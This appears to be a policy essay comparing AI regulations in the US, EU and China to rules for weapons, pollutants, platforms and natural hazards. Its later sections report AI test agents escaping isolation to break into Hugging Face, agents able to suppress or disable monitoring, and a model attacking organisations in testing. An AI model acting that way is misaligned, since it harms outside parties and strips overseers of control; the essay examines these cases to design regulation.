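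Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a spy could copy a frontier model without creating any duty to report. A rule that treated weights like enriched uranium would cover any theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to this by asking companies that sign it to report the theft of weights within five days.

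New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition, copies most of California's system, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the law when it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

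Neither state gives victims a new right to compensation, though both leave existing negligence and product law in place. Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### The June order on two Anthropic models

The federal government came closest to treating a model as a weapon on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including to foreign persons anywhere, even its own employees. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models because it couldn't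 reliably screen users by nationality.

The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department can use the Act to tell a company by private letter that an activity needs a licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never about every foreigner's access to a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the directive stretched laws on transferring technology to cover using it.

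Accounts of the reason for the export controls differ. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered these weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, which is an argument from marginal risk. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

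Commerce then authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on June 30 it ended the order (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Within eighteen days, the policy had moved from something like weapons control to customer checks, and then back to no special restriction. The episode shows that a government can withdraw a model quickly if the developer runs it on its own computers and hasn't published the weights.

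### Chips and remote access

Chip controls have lasted longer, but they haven't become steadily stricter. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. BIS requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer to screen its customers, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

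ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes another condition, that the total computing power of the exported chips can't exceed half of that shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Unlike the IAEA's significant quantities, this limit rises whenever American companies buy more, so it protects an American lead instead of marking a dangerous amount.

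Licences for physical chips also left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent computing from a data centre in another country. BIS closed much of it with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

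That unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units,

and the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use and some research, but not a competitive effort to train the largest models. It also counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't get around it by dividing the chips between buildings.

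Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until January 19, so the details may change. The government relies largely on exporters to find out what their customers do, and the rule does not create an international inspection body.

The November rule also formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. American export law therefore restricts the machines that produce AI models much more clearly than the models themselves. If weights are like enriched uranium, this amounts to guarding the centrifuges but not the uranium they enrich. The approach makes more sense if officials mainly want to limit how much AI a rival can train and run.

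### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord of September 29, 2026, which covers American developers in the United States. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

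*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and have no findings for years.

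The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Its list of dangers, which includes biological and chemical threats, comes from the comparison with weapons, but its use of auditors comes from corporate finance. Perhaps coincidentally, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force as director of national intelligence, used to run the agency that oversees American companies' financial reporting. Financial auditors, however, apply accounting standards that their clients didn't write, and they face legal penalties for helping to conceal fraud. Under the accord, the companies will meet to develop the standards that auditors will judge them by.

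### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China have come closest to agreement on actual weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

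These statements provide no definitions, inspectors or penalties. An officer who approves every recommendation from a machine within seconds is still formally in control, and many of the national security specialists surveyed in 2026 feared that kind of misplaced trust. A channel for reporting AI incidents, which Washington announced after an earlier summit in September, may be more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

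### The measures side by side

| Measure and status | Trigger | Precaution | Liability | Monitoring | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules (postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Particular uses | Checks before sale | Fines, no compensation | Provider watches the product after sale | Dual-use platform |
| AI Act, systemic-risk tier (enforceable since August 2026) | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Tests, risk reduction, security | Fines, no compensation | Incident reports; Commission can examine models | Weapon in its trigger, ordinary product in its duties |
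| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn in 2025) | Harm through somebody's fault | None directly | Negligence with easier proof | Disclosure in court | Dual-use platform |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (products sold after 9 December 2026) | A defect that causes harm | None directly | Strict, without a cap | Disclosure in court | Ordinary product |
| SB 53 (in effect) | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework | Penalties up to $1 million, no compensation | Incident reports to the emergency agency | Weapon in its trigger, natural hazard in its monitoring |
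| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million | Incident reports within 72 hours | Same mixture as SB 53 |
| June export order (ended June 30) | Foreign access to two models | Licence | Export penalties only | Screening by nationality | Weapon |
| November chip rule (in effect, open to comment) | More than 12 million units for companies from embargoed countries | Licence | Export penalties only | Exporters check their customers | Weapon |
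| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Internal controls | None | Internal team, auditor, board committee | None of the four; financial auditing |
| US and Chinese statements (not binding) | Military decisions | Human control | None | A planned incident channel | Weapon |

### Which comparison dominates where

The United States treats AI as a weapon when foreigners might get it and much more like electricity when Americans use it. An American company can train a model of any size without a federal licence, but it may need one to supply a Chinese company with 800 chips. Nuclear policy also distinguishes between countries, but it requires domestic plants to be licensed too. The federal government has therefore applied the nuclear comparison to rivals but mostly not to accidents.

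California and New York treat the largest developers somewhat like operators of hazardous plants, who must write safety plans and report accidents. The EU relies mainly on product-safety rules, which fit the dual-use comparison where they sort AI by use. Its systemic-risk tier is closer to the weapons comparison because the rules depend on the model rather than the customer.

China is harder to classify because its measures are spread over several systems. Its emergency plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes. Since September 2025 it has also required labels on AI-generated content, one of the few rules anywhere that fit the comparison of AI to a diffuse pollutant. The AI Act has similar requirements for deepfakes. But none of the measures in the table taxes AI's effects on society or caps their total, although experts consider gradual harms about as serious as sudden ones.

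The November chip rule follows one comparison most consistently, since it identifies a scarce input, sets a quantity and requires a licence, but it lacks the inspectors that make nuclear safeguards credible. Mixing comparisons isn't always a fault. SB 53 uses computing power to determine who is regulated and incident reports to track what goes wrong, and these two ideas need not come from the same hazard. Mixing is a problem when one part of a law depends on something that another part leaves out, as when the accord relies on auditors but gives them no independent standards.

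### Liability is the least developed choice

Every American measure in the table sets out some precaution, and most include monitoring, but none establishes who compensates the victims of an AI disaster. The penalties are also small. SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, a thousandth of its $1 billion threshold for property damage. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A 3% fine under the AI Act would cost that developer $1.5 billion, enough to affect its decisions, but the money wouldn't go to the victims.

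Legislators may have left liability out because ordinary negligence and product law already apply, which is roughly the Trump administration's view. That is a fair reason not to write a new rule for a chatbot that injures one person, since courts can adapt old rules as cases arise. But it doesn't address losses larger than the developer's assets. Nuclear law handles such losses through compulsory insurance and a shared pool. No measure in the table includes either, even those that otherwise resemble weapons control.

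There is also a smaller gap in monitoring. Most of the measures collect information from developers or exporters, and hardly any track AI's effects on news, jobs or professional skills. Incident reports won't fill this gap, because a gradual decline doesn't happen on a particular date that someone could report.

### Other reasons for the resemblance

A law can resemble the rules for another hazard even if nobody who wrote it had that hazard in mind. California may send incident reports to its emergency agency because the agency already had staff who take urgent reports. New York gave a similar job to a financial regulator, but that doesn't show that its lawmakers were comparing AI to banking.

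Legal powers also limit which hazard's rules lawmakers can copy for AI. The EU has broad authority to set common rules for goods and services in its single market, but national security remains the responsibility of its member states, and the AI Act excludes military systems. The EU would probably have written something like a product-safety law even if all its officials had compared AI to nuclear weapons. The US Commerce Department already had a statute for controlling exports but no general power over unsafe models. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies.

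Lobbying can remove the most expensive requirements that a comparison supports. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that many technology companies opposed. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors. SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophes but dropped both requirements. New York's law lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases in a similar way. The earlier versions show that many legislators wanted the power to stop the hazard at its source, while the final texts alone suggest that they saw AI as a hazard to report and prepare for.

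Drafts are better evidence of a comparison's influence than final laws, and features that legislators didn't take from existing law are better still. Compute thresholds are the clearest case, because product-safety law doesn't usually regulate products by the amount of resources used to make them. They suggest that the idea of controlling a scarce input influenced legislators in the EU, California and New York. But legislators also adopted the thresholds for convenience, since a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do.

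## How to choose between comparisons or combine them

No single comparison could suit everything that AI laws cover. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media calls all these bills "AI legislation". A regulator doesn't have to decide what AI as a whole resembles, and it is easier to start from one specific harm, list its properties, and borrow only the rules that depend on them.

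### Describing one harm at a time

Six properties affect most choices about precaution, liability and monitoring:

| Property | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did a person want the harm? | Customer checks and punishment work against misuse; accidents call for testing and better design |
| Number of sources | How many people or companies could cause it? | Inspectors can visit ten companies but not ten million users |
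| Reversibility | Can anyone repair the damage? | If not, the rule has to apply beforehand |
| Traceability | Can a victim show who caused it? | If not, lawsuits fail and victims need a fund |
| Response to regulation | Does the source behave differently when rules or defences change? | If not, only preparation helps; if so, rules can reduce the hazard, but evasion is also possible |
| Share of harmless use | How much useful activity would a restriction stop? | A high share favours rules for particular uses |

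One AI model can come under two quite different rules if it poses two different hazards. Scammers who use cloned voices on the phone intend the harm, there are thousands of them, and their victims can rarely find out who called. Most uses of synthetic voices are harmless, and banks can sometimes reverse the victims' payments. A licence for AI developers would achieve little against these scams, while better checks at banks would stop many of them. But if the same model could also help someone make a dangerous virus, the damage would be irreversible, so the developer should restrict that ability before release.

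A rule suits a harm only if the harm has the particular properties the rule requires to work, however many others it shares with the comparison hazard. A harm could resemble nuclear proliferation in five of the six properties and still be unsuitable for inspections, because it comes from millions of sources.

People can still argue over the description, much as they argue over reference classes. For example, they may disagree about whether an incident was a cyberattack or a failed test. But they can check most of the answers, for instance by counting the companies able to train a certain kind of model. Checking such answers is easier than settling whether AI is "like" a bomb.

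### Vermeer's conditions for borrowing from history

Vermeer uses a similar method in a study for RAND, an American research organisation, and compares four technologies on the characteristics that mattered most to how governments dealt with them:

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that governments can control? | Dual-use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
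| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Less so as time passes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and biotechnology would look more dangerous now.

Vermeer concludes that an international system like the nuclear one could suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Governments would also have to agree on the danger, and Vermeer doubts that speculative scenarios will persuade them. The system should also share AI's benefits, so that other countries have less reason to build their own AI. If AI poses minimal risks, governments could leave most standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet.

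For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer prefers the genetic-engineering model, in which trusted bodies such as America's National Academies help researchers agree on norms. Legal controls are an alternative, but those on encryption software raised doubts under American free-speech law. Norms may still be too weak for AI this dangerous. Vermeer points out that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments ignored it themselves, but thinks a pause might succeed after an incident that made the public starkly aware of the danger.

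The right match can also change. A model that needs a huge data centre this year may need only ordinary computers a few years later, and the nuclear approach would then stop working. A law based on this kind of matching should therefore have a review date. Vermeer's scheme recommends the internet's light rules only where risks are minimal, so it gives little guidance on a model that is nearly always harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Slow harms, such as doctors losing their skills, also don't fit any of its three scenarios well.

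### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents carried out the attack together over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

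Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack, so customer checks and criminal penalties would have done little to prevent it. All the agents belonged to one company, and only a few companies test models this capable, so inspectors could cover every such company. Tracing the attack to OpenAI was not a problem once Hugging Face had noticed it. Whether the damage can be reversed is harder to judge, because a company can repair its servers but can't recall copied data, and a similar attack on a hospital could kill patients.

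OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, which suggests that it responds to outside pressure. Its agents may be harder to control. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in an early October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Nearly all testing is harmless, and regulators want more of it. A ban on testing dangerous models might only lead companies to release them untested.

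On these facts, the best precaution is probably to require developers to securely contain any test of a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and to have outsiders check the containment. Strict liability seems reasonable because the source of the damage is known, the company can pay for damage on this scale, and a court would struggle to judge how carefully the test was run. Monitoring should happen during the test and use systems the agents can't switch off.

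The models involved match nuclear technology on all four of Vermeer's characteristics, but this doesn't mean IAEA-style safeguards would have helped, because IAEA inspectors look for states that secretly divert material, while OpenAI lost control of its own test. Safety rules for reactor operators are a closer comparison.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions, which a regulator can use without naming any past hazard. Here they are for cyberattacks in general, as Chin classifies them, and for the July break-in:

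| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Cyberattacks, according to Chin | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Intentional | No person seems to have intended it |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | People, AI or both | Variable | AI agents |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single agent | Hundreds of agents |
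| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Mostly linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders too | Internal | An outside company |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of another effect | First-order | First-order |

Chin lists safeguards for most of these categories. Someone who looked up "cyberattack" would find customer checks among the measures for intentional harm, but the July event involved no customer. Classifying the event itself leads to more useful measures, including analysis of why AI incidents happen, better visibility into what agents do, and maps of how they interact. Because the event harmed an outsider, Chin's safeguards would also include an assessment of the system's wider impact.

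The difference matters because Chin works through only six risks, while the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, so the existing labels will often fit a new incident badly. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and gives no probabilities. The dimensions leave out reversibility and the share of use that is harmless, so they are better for finding possible safeguards than for deciding whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

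### California's lawsuit and the European inquiry

The four comparisons lead to different responses to the break-in, and neither official response follows just one of them:

| | Precaution | Who pays | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | Hugging Face and others strengthen their defences | Victims and their insurers | Shared warnings of attacks |
| Weapon | A licence for such tests, with containment standards | The developer, if the law treats testing like blasting | Inspectors at the test site |
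| Pollutant | A charge or limit on risky tests | Developers, through nuisance suits or a fund | A count of incidents across the industry |
| Dual-use platform | Rules for security testing as a particular use | The user at fault, in this case OpenAI | Records of what the agents did |
| California's lawsuit | A court order to change OpenAI's practices | OpenAI, through penalties and surrendered profits | Evidence from the investigation and the trial |
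| European Commission | Possible orders to reduce risks | A possible fine of up to 3% of yearly sales | Requests for information |

California served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on November 16. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance. American governments have long used public nuisance law against polluters. Ten Californian cities and counties, for example, used it to sue paint makers over lead in old houses, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Public nuisance law suits the break-in partly because a court can order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it does more harm.

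The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that people "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. This is the usual argument about an externality, and it rejects the idea that potential victims should prepare as they would for a storm. But much of the complaint resembles a negligence case. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, which keeps attention on the company's decisions.

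OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence against a nuisance claim, since a factory owner can't excuse smoke by pointing out that the factory next door also pollutes, but it is a good reason to prefer a rule for all developers over a lawsuit against one. The suit that Platkin LLP filed for the non-profits against five AI companies cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of similar incidents.

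The penalties may also be small. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 500 agents as one violation, the maximum would be $1.25 million. The surrendered profits could be worth more, but it is hard to estimate how much a company earned from carelessness in an internal test. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

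In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents, including whether any EU-based organisation had been affected. Anthropic has said that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. Stanciuc writes that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Euronews headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is fair, because the inquiry depends on an untested part of the AI Act. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the incidents happened during research would matter less under a test of the six properties, because a break-in does its victim the same harm whether or not the model is on sale.

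### Deciding when the right comparison is unknown

Sometimes regulators have to act before they can describe the harm, perhaps because the model doesn't exist yet. Suppose a new kind of model may turn out to be weapon-like and cause a loss of 100, or platform-like and cause no serious loss. Licensing costs 10 and averts the whole loss if the model is weapon-like. Monitoring costs 1 and averts 40. If the model is platform-like, there is nothing to avert and the money is wasted. With *p* as the probability that the model is weapon-like, the total costs are:

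| Policy | Weapon-like | Platform-like | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Monitor | 1 + 60 = 61 | 1 | 1 + 60*p* |
| License | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A regulator who wants the lowest expected cost should do nothing when *p* is below 2.5%, monitor when it is between 2.5% and 15%, and license when it is above 15%. The first threshold is where the expected cost of monitoring, 1 + 60*p*, equals that of doing nothing, 100*p*. The second is where the expected cost of monitoring equals that of licensing, 10. People who disagree about whether AI is more like a weapon or a platform can still agree on monitoring if one of them puts *p* at 4% and the other at 14%.

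But some people think nobody can estimate *p*. They could use *minimax regret*, a rule that doesn't need it. Regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost, given how things turned out. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

| Policy | Regret if weapon-like | Regret if platform-like | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
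| Do nothing | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Monitor | 61 − 10 = 51 | 1 | 51 |
| License | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Licensing is the better choice whatever the chance that the model is weapon-like. It appeals because an unnecessary licence means a loss of only 10, while failing to require a necessary one could mean a far larger loss. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities, yet they oppose restrictions because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. Doubt about the probability therefore doesn't determine the policy by itself.

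We have good reasons to reject minimax regret here. If the chance of harm is one in a million, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.0001, yet someone following the rule would still spend 10 to avoid it. People usually know enough to rule out some probabilities, even if they can't settle on one number.

The choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would pick. Suppose the government could subsidise the model, with a gain of 60 if the model is platform-like and a loss of 200 if it is weapon-like. The subsidy's largest regret is 190, so the rule rejects it. But its possible gain raises every other policy's regret in the platform-like case by 60. The largest regret is now 70 for licensing and 61 for monitoring, so the rule switches to monitoring, although neither policy has changed. An official could therefore influence the result by choosing which unattractive options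 to include.

So far, both methods have treated the decision as final. Suppose instead that in half of cases, monitoring reveals a weapon-like model early enough for the government to license it and avert the whole loss. The expected cost of monitoring then falls to 1 + 35*p*, and monitoring remains the best choice until *p* reaches about 26%. This depends on the monitoring working. In July, OpenAI heard about the attack from its victim, and agents that can suppress alerts would make early detection even less likely. Waiting for a warning is also a much worse choice if the first disaster could be irreversible.

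A narrower licence may be better than any of these policies. If it covered only the most dangerous tests, cost 2 and averted 80, its expected cost would be 2 + 20*p*. That is lower than the expected cost of the other policies for any *p* between about 7% and 40%, even if monitoring gives early warning in half of cases. Makrehchi proposes a similar division, in which ordinary uses would come under standards, audits and liability, while extreme ones would also face capability thresholds, staged release, emergency shutdown and international coordination. One model can serve both kinds of use, so the stricter rules have to depend on both what the model can do and how the developer is using it.

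### Whether mixing comparisons makes law incoherent

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that regulators have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product in one law, as infrastructure in another and as a platform in a third. The result, they say, is an "incoherent patchwork". For example, they say the United States restricts exports of advanced chips but does little at home about the catastrophic risks that the same computing power makes possible. They compare this to Bitcoin, which American authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when they regulate trading.

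Some combinations conflict, as when a regulator wants developers to look for dangers but courts excuse developers who did not know about them. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability alone is therefore inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover many of the risks. The remedy is to add rules that apply before harm occurs, and to have the government or neutral experts check that developers investigate properly.

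Combining approaches can also make a company pay twice for the same harm. If a company expects to cause $1 million of damage and has to pay both a $1 million tax and $1 million in compensation, it will spend up to $2 million to prevent that damage. Legislators could avoid this by deducting one payment from the other.

But governments often apply several kinds of rule to one technology. Drivers need licences and insurance, manufacturers are liable for defective brakes, and regulators limit exhaust fumes. These rules are coherent because they deal with different harms and a driver can obey them all. An essay in Lawfare argues for treating AI like medicines and medical devices, which need approval before sale but can still lead to lawsuits afterwards. Even Bitcoin's several classifications are inconvenient rather than contradictory, since people can pay tax on a coin and still obey the trading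 rules.

Lawyers often combine legal theories in one case. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count case over ChatGPT that includes negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state doesn't have to decide at the start which theory is right, but the court must eventually sort them out, and the uncertainty in the meantime is expensive for developers. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also propose diverse approaches to AI liability, but say the "critical question" is whether tort law can use them effectively for what looks from a distance like one subject.

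A legislator can check a draft for conflicting rules by writing down who must do what, and when, under each rule. The draft has a serious fault if it gives a company two duties that it can't both fulfil. Rules don't need fixing just because they come from different hazards, though small companies may need to deal with a single agency instead of five.

### AI that acts for itself

The Digital Gorilla proposal also makes a deeper objection, that comparing some AI systems with any older technology is misleading because they no longer work as tools. It would treat such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and companies, and design checks and balances among the four. Under the proposal, a system counts as an actor if others have to adjust to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily get around it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts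 would be an example. The proposal doesn't claim that such a system is conscious or should have rights.

This is a useful warning about comparing AI to earthquakes, bombs, exhaust fumes and power grids, none of which chooses a way around its controls. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues defend their proposal to treat AI agents as actors with another comparison, to how the law came to treat companies as actors. Unlike a company, an AI agent usually has no assets that a court can seize. Treating OpenAI's agents as actors wouldn't provide money for the damage at Hugging Face, so the court would still have to decide what OpenAI owes.

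The proposal also suits some systems better than others, because it emphasises AI that institutions have built into their routines and can't easily remove. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were in a test that the company could presumably have stopped if it had noticed what they were doing.

The law has long dealt with things that act for themselves. Courts in England and America hold the keeper of a tiger strictly liable if it escapes and hurts someone, whatever the animal's intent. Banks guard against dishonest employees by requiring two people to approve large payments and by keeping records that those employees can't alter. These comparisons fit the July break-in better in some ways than any of the four hazards, and they support controls that don't rely on the agent's cooperation. They are also imperfect because, unlike an AI agent, a tiger can't copy itself and an employee can go to prison.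 But as with Hatz's defence of the nuclear comparison, an imperfect comparison can still support a good rule if the rule doesn't depend on the part that fails.

The objection would be much stronger if AI systems could reliably defeat monitoring, hide copies of themselves or influence the officials who regulate them. Records and approval rules would then give false reassurance, and holding the owner liable would help only if the owner could still control the system. Regulators would have to focus on whether developers should build and run such systems at all, because the usual remedies work only if someone can step in afterwards.
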